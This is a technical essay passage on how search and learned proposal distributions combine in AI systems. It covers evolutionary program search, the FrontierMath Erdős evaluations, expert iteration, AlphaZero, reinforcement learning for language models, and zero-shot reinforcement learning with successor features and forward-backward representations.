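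Noisy scoring can waste much of the search. In another test, the systems designed fixed sequences of language-model calls for answering competition mathematics questions. The designs they selected lost more than 10% in accuracy on new questions, while a majority vote of the model's answers lost only about 5%. When Gideoni and colleagues repeated the original evaluations more times, the selected designs scored lower than before, which suggests that they had been selected partly by luck.

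Similar results hold for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Gideoni and colleagues report that Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding such proofs. That paper describes DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, whose basic version runs several independent copies of a language model. Each copy edits a draft proof, has Lean check it after every turn, and uses the error messages to revise it. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes a version in which the model also sees rated earlier attempts and can send parts of the proof to a specialised prover.

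### Weaker models and random mutation

Researchers can test how much a language model's proposals matter by changing the model and keeping the rest of the system the same. *CodeEvolve* (2025) did this with another open-source system on a problem where AlphaEvolve's best reported score was 2.93794. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini all beat that score within the usual budget. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, fell short at first but reached 2.93957 after 50 more rounds. More search could therefore make up for weaker proposals here, though it could not do so for the Pythia models in programming contests.

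All the methods that Gideoni and colleagues compared get their programs from a language model, so the results don't show how much better the model's suggestions are than random mutations. Random mutation can be less crude than typing characters at random, which would be blind search. Genetic programming, which people used long before language models could write code, usually swaps whole expressions so that the result still runs. A fairer baseline would use mutations of this kind with the same scoring program and the same number of trials.

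### Erdős problems with a fixed budget

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a more recent comparison of language models. The test consists of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Five models each got one attempt, with up to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

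Further attempts make it unlikely that Astra's two successes, against none for the other models, were due to chance, as two successes alone could easily have been. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Astra solved one of these conjectures in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, and that each of the ten solutions cost less than $300. The other four models made a total of eight attempts at these conjectures, and all eight failed.

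Spending more helped only a little. With larger budgets and some changes to the setup, Astra solved three more conjectures, for a total of five. All attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. Researchers tried 56 of the remaining conjectures two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. Like Gemma-2B on programming contests, Astra solved a few problems repeatedly and most not at all. Some of the rest may still be within reach of AI systems. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

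Every model faced the same final checker, but this doesn't show that Astra's advantage came from better proposals, because the models could also use Lean while they worked. They could test part of a proof, read the error messages, and then repair the proof or try something else. They also had a computer algebra system, could search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, and could hand parts of the work to other copies of themselves. Each model therefore suggested ideas, did much of the evaluation, and managed the search, and its final score reflects all three.

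The score also depends on how well a model can translate an argument into Lean, which can be a huge job. An OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model could have a correct idea for one of the 68 conjectures and still run out of money before completing the formal proof.

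Equal budgets don't give every model the same number of candidates either, because prices and the length of each attempt differ. In this test, the budgets were also unequal at first. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's actual prices. They corrected the score by excluding a third solution that had actually cost $405. But the remaining budget shown to Astra during its attempts was wrong, and it might have worked differently with the right figure.

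To find out why the four unsuccessful models failed, researchers could give them the main idea of one of Astra's proofs, without the details. If a model then completed the proof within the same budget, it had probably lacked a good proposal. If it still failed, it had trouble at least partly with developing the idea, recognising mistakes or writing the proof in Lean.

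## What happens when a system is trained on the results of its own search?

A planner can search for a good action, carry it out and discard everything else the search found. A developer can instead save the results and train the proposal distribution to produce them directly. The next search then starts from better candidates, and its results can serve as training data in turn. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named this loop expert iteration. Each round has four steps:

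1. The current network plays games against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. From each position, a tree search guided by the network works out which moves are best.
3. A new network learns to predict the search's choices.
4. The search takes the new network as its proposal distribution.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex with a 9 × 9 board. Their first search had no network and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. A network trained on 400,000 of this search's choices won 87 of 162 games against it without running any simulations, while the search ran 10,000 per move. A new search that used the network's proposals beat the original in 97% of games. Doubling the original's simulations, without adding the network, produced a win rate of only 56% against the original.

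A network that learned how often the search had tried each move was about 50 Elo points stronger than one that learned only which move the search chose, although the two were about equally good at predicting that choice. From the move counts, the network also learns which other moves were nearly as good. This information matters in a later search because one of those moves may turn out to be better.

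A round of training can improve the network only until it plays as well as the search it imitates. If searching no longer improves on the network's choices, training on the results won't help. In Hex, search kept improving on the network for enough rounds that later networks, playing without search, comfortably beat the searches from earlier rounds. The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, with the same number of simulations.

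### How the gains add up

Picking the best of N candidates adds only about one bit of divergence from the original distribution each time N doubles. Training on the winners avoids this limit. If a network copies the distribution of best-of-ten winners exactly, picking the best of ten from the new network is the same as picking the best of 100 from the old one. After *r* rounds, the network's output is distributed like the best of N*ʳ* original candidates. Ten rounds with N = 10 are therefore equivalent to picking the best of ten billion, a divergence of 31.8 bits, compared with 5.2 bits for a single selection from a hundred candidates.

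Each round of training needs many groups of ten plans, and the groups must contain plans worth imitating. In the ten-step example, if the evaluator scores plans only as successes or failures, about one in a billion groups of ten random plans contains the right one. Until such a group turns up, the selected plans are no better than the rest, and further rounds of training don't improve the system.

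The result is very different if the evaluator counts correct steps and the network learns how often the winners get each step right. A blind plan averages one correct step, and the best of ten averages 2.6. When the network gets 26% of steps right, the best of ten averages 4.8. The next two rounds raise this to 7.2 and 9.2, and in the fifth round nearly every winner is completely correct. Five rounds of exact copying would amount to picking the best of 100,000 blind plans, which usually has only six or seven correct steps. The network does better because it can combine correct steps from different winners into a new plan.

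### Starting from random play

AlphaZero began with random network weights, so its proposals carried no information about good moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. Such progress from a random start seems impossible if blind search fails in large action spaces.

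For each position, AlphaZero's network outputs move probabilities *p* and an estimate *v* of the result. Training minimises

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²,

where *z* is the actual result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), π(*a*) is the probability that the search gave to move *a*, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The network thus learns from the results of games as well as from the search.

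The results are informative from the beginning because both players are equally bad. With two equal players and no draws, each wins half the time, and every game supplies one bit about which play was better. An attempt at the ten-step task almost always fails, so it supplies only about 0.0000000035 bits on average. A random player would learn almost as little from games against Stockfish, because it would lose whatever it did. Random chess games often end in draws, which weaken the signal, but enough games have a winner for learning to start. The opponent improves at the same rate as the network, so the games stay informative.

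When a win is one or two moves away, the search can reach finished positions and score them accurately from the rules, without relying on the network. Training then teaches the network that positions just before a win are good, and later searches can favour moves that lead to those positions from earlier in the game. Knowledge can spread this way from the end of the game towards the opening. As in AlphaGo Zero, random noise in the move probabilities keeps an early mistake from permanently excluding a good move.

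AlphaZero therefore only had to detect that some moves did slightly better than others against an opponent of its own strength, much as the planner with a step-counting evaluator does. It didn't have to find a brilliant game by luck. The trained network made the search highly selective. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and won 28 and drew 72 of the 100 games between them. It also discovered the 12 most common human openings on its own.

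So a planner's proposals don't have to come from people or from an earlier competent agent. But most tasks have no evenly matched opponent, so a robot that moves at random may get no reward for improving slightly.

### Training language models on their own successes

Training from scratch is especially difficult with language. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the space of possible texts is exponentially larger than the space of moves in Go. A random network would almost never write a correct proof, so developers start from a model already trained to imitate human text.

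STaR, introduced by Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, resembles expert iteration. The model writes out its reasoning for problems with known answers, and a program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer. The model then trains on these attempts, and the process repeats. When the model gets a problem wrong, it receives the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. This can provide training data for problems where ordinary sampling produces no correct attempts. *Rejection fine-tuning* also trains on successful samples, usually without such hints. In *best-of-N distillation*, an evaluator scores N responses to each prompt, and the model learns to produce the highest-scoring one in a single attempt.

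Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts. If it copied the distribution of its successful answers exactly, it would solve that problem every time after one round of training. A problem it never solved would contribute no examples, so any progress on it would have to come from what the model learns on other problems.

Some methods don't check the answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes them as *sharpening*, which means shifting a model towards responses that it scores highly, for instance because it assigns them high probability. This can help if the model's scores correlate with quality but sampling rarely finds high-scoring responses. Training then stores the result of a compute-intensive search so that later users don't have to repeat it. The model receives no outside information about which answers are correct, so sharpening can also make it more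 confident in a common mistake, as majority voting can.

Reinforcement learning uses failures as well as successes. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of G answers to the same problem. Suppose *n* of them are correct, and some feature, such as a particular shortcut, appears in *k*⁺ of the correct answers and *k*⁻ of the wrong ones. When rewards are 0 or 1, the pressure on that feature is proportional to

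*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(G − *n*).

Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in two of four correct answers and nine of twelve wrong ones. The difference in frequency is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so reinforcement learning discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning would discard the wrong answers and train on the four correct ones, so it would teach the shortcut from the two that contain it. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) found a similar difference in an experiment with rewriting strings of symbols. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off while still using many invalid shortcuts, whereas reinforcement learning kept improving and settled mostly on valid ones.

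### Can training go beyond what the model could already sample?

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning by counting how many problems each solved at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models solved more with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems that include images.

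In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, 450 steps of training raised the share of test problems solved in one attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, the original model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original model's successes. The researchers read its correct answers to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24.

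On this evidence, training mainly reduced the need for selection by making correct proposals more likely, so answers that once took many samples to find now came up in a few. The sampling used in training can also explain why the trained model no longer solved some problems. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, 256 attempts will include a success about 72% of the time, but a group of eight, the size used in this experiment, will include one only 4% of the time. Training therefore rarely reinforces the correct answer, and changes that help on other problems can make it even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are concentrated on such problems, and that keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them preserves the rare solutions.

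A model trained on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Unlike a model trained on its own samples, it got its new proposals from another system's training.

Other researchers replied that a model can learn to combine skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned to apply functions *f* and *g* separately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)), which its earlier training had not included.

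Abdulsalam and colleagues studied such combinations in a setting where they could check every step. They trained a small network on single rewriting rules, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. On the two hardest levels, the original network solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the network trained with reinforcement learning solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rules into one valid step. However, the researchers had made these levels hard by setting a length limit too short for the ordinary solution. Some of the gain therefore came from writing shorter solutions, a real skill but narrower than solving a new kind of problem.

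They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. With 16 attempts per circuit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. The starting model rarely solved these circuits in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a simplification that was never demonstrated or needed in training, on seven of the nine circuits where it applied.

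Length limits complicate the comparison for ordinary models too. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. Problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved, 3.5% still counted as such after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

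Several other studies find larger gains. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to write formal specifications for programs. *KARL* (2026) trains an agent that looks up information to answer questions, and *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models partway through their original training.

| Study | Attempts per problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Up to 1,024 for both models | The original model overtakes the trained one |
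| Yang | 8 for both models | Newly solved problems add at most 2.1 points |
| *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* | 32 for both models | The trained model solves more school mathematics problems |
| *KARL* | 2 for the trained model, 16 for the original | The trained model scores higher |
| *AuXSpec* | 256 for both models | The trained model solves 96.3%, its starting model 85.7% |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues, symbol rewriting | 16 for the trained model, 1,024 for the original | The trained model solves problems at two levels where the original solves none |

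The results from 2, 16 or 32 attempts don't contradict Yue and colleagues, whose original models often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up with the trained ones. *AuXSpec* is stronger evidence, because within 256 attempts the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model didn't, while the starting model solved only one that the trained model didn't. Even there, the trained model's lead shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts, partly because it was running out of problems to solve. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for agents that use tools over several turns, with the trained agent's lead widening as attempts increase. Tools return information during a task, so these agents can build on partial results in a way that sampling complete answers doesn't allow.

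No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a model is unable to produce an answer. A model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. I think it is more useful to ask which solutions the model produces often enough for training to find them. Qu proposes measuring this separately from whether the model can carry out each part of a solution. In experiments with three small language models, some that performed every part reliably still failed to learn the combination, because they never sampled a complete solution in training. A modest number of worked examples was enough for reinforcement learning to take over. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training has nothing to reinforce on problems where no sample is correct, so it needs some outside structure to reach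 them. AlphaZero gets this structure automatically from self-play.

### The objective moves into the proposals

A network that learns from selected actions also learns something about the rule that selected them. Suppose a cook trains for a year on the choices of an evaluator that always picks quick dinners. Even without the evaluator, the cook will then still think of quick dinners first.

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, we can say exactly what the policy has absorbed. The policy that maximises reward *r* minus β times the divergence from the base model is

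π\*(*y*) ∝ π_base(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

Taking logarithms and comparing two responses gives

*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂) = β [log π\*(*y*₁)/π_base(*y*₁) − log π\*(*y*₂)/π_base(*y*₂)].

With β = 1, if training multiplies the probability of soup by four and halves the probability of an omelette, the reward for soup must have been higher by log 8, or about 2.1. Anyone with the policies from before and after training can therefore recover the difference in reward between any two responses without the evaluator. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the recovered differences would also be approximate.

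The policy can also act on the old objective by itself. In most of the tasks Hamrick and colleagues tested, MuZero agents kept most of their score without searching at test time, even though they no longer compared predicted outcomes. If the evaluator had made systematic mistakes, the policy would have learned those as well. A language model trained by an evaluator that overrates long answers will go on writing long answers after the developer removes the evaluator.

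### Search inside the network

In chess, a network can store much of what a search finds. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games. Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, had evaluated the legal moves in each position, giving about 15 billion examples, and the network learned to predict these evaluations. To play, it scores every legal move and takes the best, without looking at any later position. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. Its skill came from Stockfish's search, which was needed only to produce the training data.

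Such a network might only recognise patterns associated with good moves, or it might work out some of the consequences internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested for the second possibility in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, using positions with one clearly best line of play. A simple probe of the network's internal activity could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disrupting the activity linked to the square of that future move also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move. This suggests that the network uses information about later moves, at least in the positions studied, but it doesn't show that the network runs a general search.

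Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban without a separate predictor or search procedure. Its internal activity encoded where it would later move and push the boxes, and when they edited this activity, the network followed the edited plan. It also solved more levels when given extra computation before its first move.

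These findings complicate experiments that compare a policy with and without search. A network of this kind can use internal look-ahead to propose a move, and removing the search procedure leaves that look-ahead in place. The score without search may therefore measure a smaller, faster search inside the network as well as stored suggestions.

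## Do proposals learned for one goal work for another?

Suppose the goal in the ten-step example changes, so that five steps need the same option as before and the other five need a different one. The old proposals still give the right option a probability of 0.5 on the shared steps, but on the changed steps they favour the old option and give the new one only 0.02. Although half of what the planner learned is still correct, a whole plan now succeeds with probability 0.5⁵ × 0.02⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is no better than blind search.

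Compared with blind search, each shared step makes the right plan five times as likely to be drawn (0.5 instead of 0.1), and each changed step makes it one-fifth as likely (0.02 instead of 0.1). The two effects cancel exactly, so the planner needs ten billion draws, the same as blind search. If the proposals were uniform on the changed steps, it would need about 3.2 million. On steps that change, proposals that strongly favor the old goal's actions can therefore be worse than uniform ones.

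| Proposals | Average draws for the old goal | Average draws for the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Old habits at every step | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| Equal mixture of old habits and uniform choice | 169,000 | 530 million |
| Old habits on shared steps, uniform on the rest | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |
| Blind search | 10 billion | 10 billion |

To drop its learned proposals only where they mislead, the planner must identify which steps the new goal changes. Mixing uniform sampling into every step avoids this requirement but makes the planner about 165 times slower at its original task. Transfer also depends heavily on how many steps the two goals share. If only two steps change, sampling from the old proposals finds the new plan in about 640,000 draws, even when each correct new step has a probability of only 0.02. In Byravan and colleagues' experiments, proposals learned from walking forward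 slowed the robots' learning of target poses, perhaps because the tasks had too few useful behaviors in common.

### Giving the policy the goal

A goal-conditioned policy π(*a* | *s*, *g*) takes a description of the goal *g* as input along with the state *s*. In the ten-step example, it could favour one option at the sixth step for the old goal and another for the new one. If it is trained on enough different goals, it may also handle goals that were not in its training data, just as a network can handle new situations that resemble old ones.

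Such a policy can learn from its failures through relabelling, also called hindsight experience replay. Suppose a robot tries to put a cup on a shelf but leaves it on the table. The attempt still shows how to get a cup to that spot on the table, so the training program stores a copy of the record with that spot as the goal and counts it as a success. Every attempt therefore provides a successful example for some goal. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, tested a version of the Atari game Ms. Pacman in which the goal could be any of 148 positions on the screen. A standard learning method failed completely until they added relabelling.

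Relabelling is more useful when outcomes have a structure the network can learn. Suppose each of the ten steps sets one digit of a ten-digit code, and the goal is to produce a particular code. A hundred random attempts will almost certainly include every option at every step, which is enough to work out how to produce any of the ten billion codes. If the outcome were a scrambled function of the whole plan, like a cryptographic hash, the network would learn from each attempt only how to produce that attempt's outcome.

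In practice, goal-conditioned policies work much better for nearby goals than for distant ones. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019), in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, used a planner to divide a distant goal into nearby ones. Their value function *V*(*s*, *g*, *t*) estimates how close the policy will get to *g* within *t* steps of leaving *s*, with 0 meaning that it arrives exactly. For a task of 100 steps, the planner looks for three subgoals that make

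*V*(*s*, *g*₁, 25), *V*(*g*₁, *g*₂, 25), *V*(*g*₂, *g*₃, 25) and *V*(*g*₃, *g*, 25)

all close to 0. It searches with the cross-entropy method and judges each chain by its weakest link. The policy then tries to reach the first subgoal, and the planner plans again from there.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push a puck to one place and then move its hand to another. The policy had trained on random goals, but the researchers tested it on five arrangements chosen to be difficult. With planned subgoals, the puck ended up less than 10 centimetres from its target after 400,000 steps of training experience, and the next best method needed five times as much. In another task, a four-legged robot had to walk around a long wall. The planner, using 11 subgoals, was the only method tested that got the robot to its goal. In both tasks, the same short-range policy did poorly without a planner.

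The policy's short-range behavior helped with goals too hard for the policy to reach alone, though they were the same kind of goal in the same environment. The value function was reliable only for goals that resembled states it had trained on. When Nasiriany and colleagues let the planner choose subgoals by adjusting the pixels of an image, it found high-scoring images that did not show any possible situation. They avoided this by searching among compact codes from a network trained on real images.

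A network can also learn to propose subgoals. In *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021) trained one network on solved puzzles to suggest states a few moves closer to the solution, and another to find the moves that reach a suggested state. With small search budgets, this planner solved more Sokoban levels and proved more inequalities than a planner that considered single moves. If the goal changed, the first network would keep suggesting states closer to the old solution, but the second might still be useful because it takes the target state as an input.

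The Rubik's Cube, another of their puzzles, is an unusually easy case for transfer. To reach a different final pattern, someone can relabel each sticker with the place where it belongs in that pattern and then solve the cube as usual. Relabeling the stickers doesn't change what the moves do, so a policy trained for one goal works for every other reachable pattern.

### Successor features

Reaching a state is only one kind of goal. Touati and Ollivier point out that a policy trained only to reach states can't be directed afterwards to go to the nearer of two targets, or to reach a target while avoiding certain places. Several methods are designed to handle any new reward without further training, an approach called *zero-shot* reinforcement learning.

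A cook can sometimes switch goals without learning anything new. Suppose an omelette takes 15 minutes and costs £9, while soup takes 50 minutes and costs £4. If each minute subtracts a tenth of a point and each pound subtracts one point, the omelette scores −10.5 and the soup −9, so the soup is better. If the guests are due soon and each minute subtracts half a point instead, the omelette scores −16.5 and the soup −29, so the omelette is better.

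Successor features extend this idea to long sequences of actions. A designer chooses features φ(*s*) that describe each state, such as the time used and money spent. The successor features of a policy π are the expected totals of these features, which *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

Φ(*s*, *a*) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(*s*ₜ₊₁)],

where γ is slightly less than 1 and gives later moments less weight. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, *w* · φ(*s*), then the value of taking action *a* and following π afterwards is *w* · Φ(*s*, *a*). Unlike an ordinary value function, the same successor features serve any choice of weights. They evaluate an existing policy, though, and a new goal may need a different policy. A universal version therefore trains on many weightings at once and takes the action with the highest *w* · Φ(*s*, *a*,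 *w*).

The designer's features limit which goals the system can pursue. If they cover only time and cost, no weights can express a preference for dinners without meat. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to replace the reward with the nearest one the features can express and follow the best policy for that reward. Since meat is expensive, the nearest reward might favor cheap dinners, and the cook would sometimes serve sausages to a guest who eats no meat. To reach arbitrary places, the system would need a separate feature for every place. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) tested many ways of learning features automatically and found only one that worked reliably with this method.

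### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward method learns its own features. It starts from the successor measure *M*, which gives the expected number of future visits to each state and action, again with less weight on later ones. For any reward *r*, the value of an action is the sum of *r* over these expected visits. But with 10,000 combinations of state and action, *M* has 100 million entries for each policy.

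The method approximates *M* using two networks, *F* and *B*, which output lists of *d* numbers. It also defines a policy for every possible list *z*:

*M*(*s*, *a*, *s*′, *a*′) ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s*′, *a*′) ρ(*s*′, *a*′)

π_*z*(*s*) = the action *a* with the highest *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*

Here *M* describes the visits that follow from policy π_*z*, and ρ is how often each combination occurs in the training data. Training needs no rewards. Given a reward *r*, the system calculates *z*ᵣ, the average of *r* × *B* over the data, and follows the policy for that *z*. If the approximation is exact, the value of each action under this policy is *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*ᵣ) · *z*ᵣ, and the policy already takes the action with the highest value in every state. Such a policy is optimal, so the system has the best policy for the new reward without any search.

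The system can also combine goals. To reach a target, it sets *z* to the target's *B*. To avoid a place on the way, it subtracts a multiple of that place's *B*. To reach the nearer of two targets, it adds their *B*s. Touati and Ollivier give working examples of all of these in mazes, with a simulated robot arm, and in Ms. Pacman. When *d* was large enough, the method reached single positions as well as policies trained specifically for that purpose.

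### Which rewards fit into a short list of numbers?

A reward function can assign a different number to every state, but the system has to summarise it in *d* numbers. The system ignores any part of the reward uncorrelated with *B*. Touati and Ollivier expected this to preserve broad patterns and blur local detail. In a maze with *d* = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) investigates whether a similarly blurred reward near the goal explains why policies from a newer zero-shot method get stuck.

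*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes forward-backward representations as able in theory to represent any reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact representation needs a dimension *d* at least as large as the number of state-action pairs. A grid of 100 squares with four moves would need 400 dimensions, and a robot whose joints move continuously would need infinitely many. If *d* is smaller, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values.

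This result is less damaging than it sounds, because Touati and Ollivier prove that the loss from imperfect training is at most proportional to the average approximation error and to the size of the largest reward. Their bound is compatible with that result because it allows larger errors when rewards are larger. For rewards of ordinary size, the approximation's practical usefulness depends on how much of a particular goal it captures, and we can't determine that from either theorem.

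The method also doesn't cover objectives that aren't sums of rewards. For example, a cook might want to serve omelettes, risotto and soup equally often over a month. If each dish has a fixed score, this mixture can never score higher than always serving the highest-scoring dish. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the standard method generally gives suboptimal policies for such objectives and develops a version for them.

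### Zero-shot results

The forward-backward method has to learn about policies that change as it learns. Zheng and colleagues also found that training did not reach an exact solution even in a problem with three states and three actions. The remaining error was small, with a KL divergence of about 0.01 between the method's policies and the optimal ones. They propose a simpler *one-step* version, which learns *F* and *B* for the policy that collected the data and then improves that policy once for each new reward.

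They compared seven zero-shot methods on simulated robots. The first three rows of the table show the average reward out of 1,000, and the other rows show success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Forward-backward | One-step version | Best of the seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 378 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 645 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25% | 30% | 34% |
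| Ant in a maze with teleporters | 16% | 11% | 29% |
| Moving a cube | 2% | 3% | 30% |
| Handling several objects | 6% | 8% | 19% |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12% | 14% | 14% |
| Handling several objects, from images | 13% | 16% | 16% |

The one-step version, which improves once on the policy that produced the data, often did better than the method that aims for an optimal policy for every reward. Its results also depend on what the data-producing policy did. Zheng and colleagues note that the one-step version may fall short when a goal requires several rounds of improvement.

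No method was best on every task. Methods that learn how far apart states are, which suits goals of reaching a particular state, scored highest in the mazes and in the object tasks without images. But the best success rates on object tasks were only 14% to 30%. Since all seven methods are zero-shot, the comparison doesn't show how much better a policy trained for each task would have been.

### Starting from human movement

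Experience gathered without a particular goal is especially unhelpful for a humanoid robot, because most random movements make it fall over. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, report that forward-backward training tends to collapse to a few policies when the data cover too little. They used recordings of human movement to add a behavioural prior, a learned tendency towards certain kinds of behaviour. The recordings contain only body positions, not the person's goal or the forces that moved the joints.

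During training, the method converts each recording into a list *z* by averaging *B* over its states. A second network learns to distinguish the recorded states from those the policy visits for the same *z*, and the policy gets extra reward when its states resemble the recorded ones. The policy still learns to pursue the rewards that *z* represents, so imitation and goal-seeking both use *z* as input. After training, a user can ask the simulated humanoid to copy a movement, reach a pose or maximise a new reward.

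The resulting model, Meta Motivo, reached about 73% of the performance of the strongest comparison methods, including some trained for specific tasks. For a humanoid, this is much better transfer than Byravan and colleagues found on their target poses, though the robots and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. A prior based on human movement probably helps most with goals that people also pursue. To cover other goals, Tirinzoni and colleagues drew some training values of *z* uniformly from all directions. This resembles mixing uniform choices into the old proposals in the ten-step example, but it varies the goals during training instead of the actions during planning.

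*BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a similar model that controls a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Without training for each task, the robot copied dances and sports movements, moved between randomly chosen poses, and followed rewards for walking at a given speed, raising its wrists or crouching. The tests on the real robot were mainly qualitative and covered a few selected tasks, so they are stronger evidence that one model can serve varied goals than of how well it serves them.

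### Can a collection of skills cover every goal?

An agent can also prepare for unknown goals by learning distinct policies, or *skills*. One common method gives the agent a label and rewards it for visiting states that reveal the label. With one label it might learn to run to the left, and with another to jump. Ideally, one of the skills will suit whatever goal comes later.

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that such a collection of policies generally lacks an optimal policy for many rewards. It describes each policy by the share of time the policy spends in each state. For rewards that depend only on the state, a policy's score is the sum, over all states, of each state's share times its reward. The achievable combinations of shares form a many-sided solid, and for every reward, at least one optimal policy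 lies at a corner. The solid can have up to |*A*|^|*S*| corners, where |*A*| is the number of actions and |*S*| the number of states.

Skill learning of this kind finds at most |*S*| distinct skills, barring coincidences. All the skills it keeps must be equally far from their average, as measured by KL divergence. The average has |*S*| − 1 adjustable numbers, and the common distance is one more. Each skill adds a condition, so |*S*| skills determine all of these numbers, and another skill would be at the same distance only by coincidence. With ten states and four actions, there can be about a million policies that are each optimal for some reward, but skill learning finds at most ten of them.

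The same paper has a more encouraging theorem. The average of the skills is the best starting point for adapting to the worst possible reward, if adaptation is penalized by the KL divergence from that starting point. Proposals that cover varied behaviour can therefore prepare an agent for an unknown goal even when none of the behaviours is right for that goal. The theorem assumes that the agent can directly choose how much time to spend in each state, which Eysenbach and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Real algorithms have to find actions that produce those times.

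The limit also applies to choosing one skill for the whole task. If a planner can switch skills at every step, it can take any action that at least one skill takes in the current state. Ten skills could then produce all of the roughly one million policies in the example, if together they propose all four actions in every state. The planner would still need a predictor and a search to find the right sequence.

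### Storing an answer for everything

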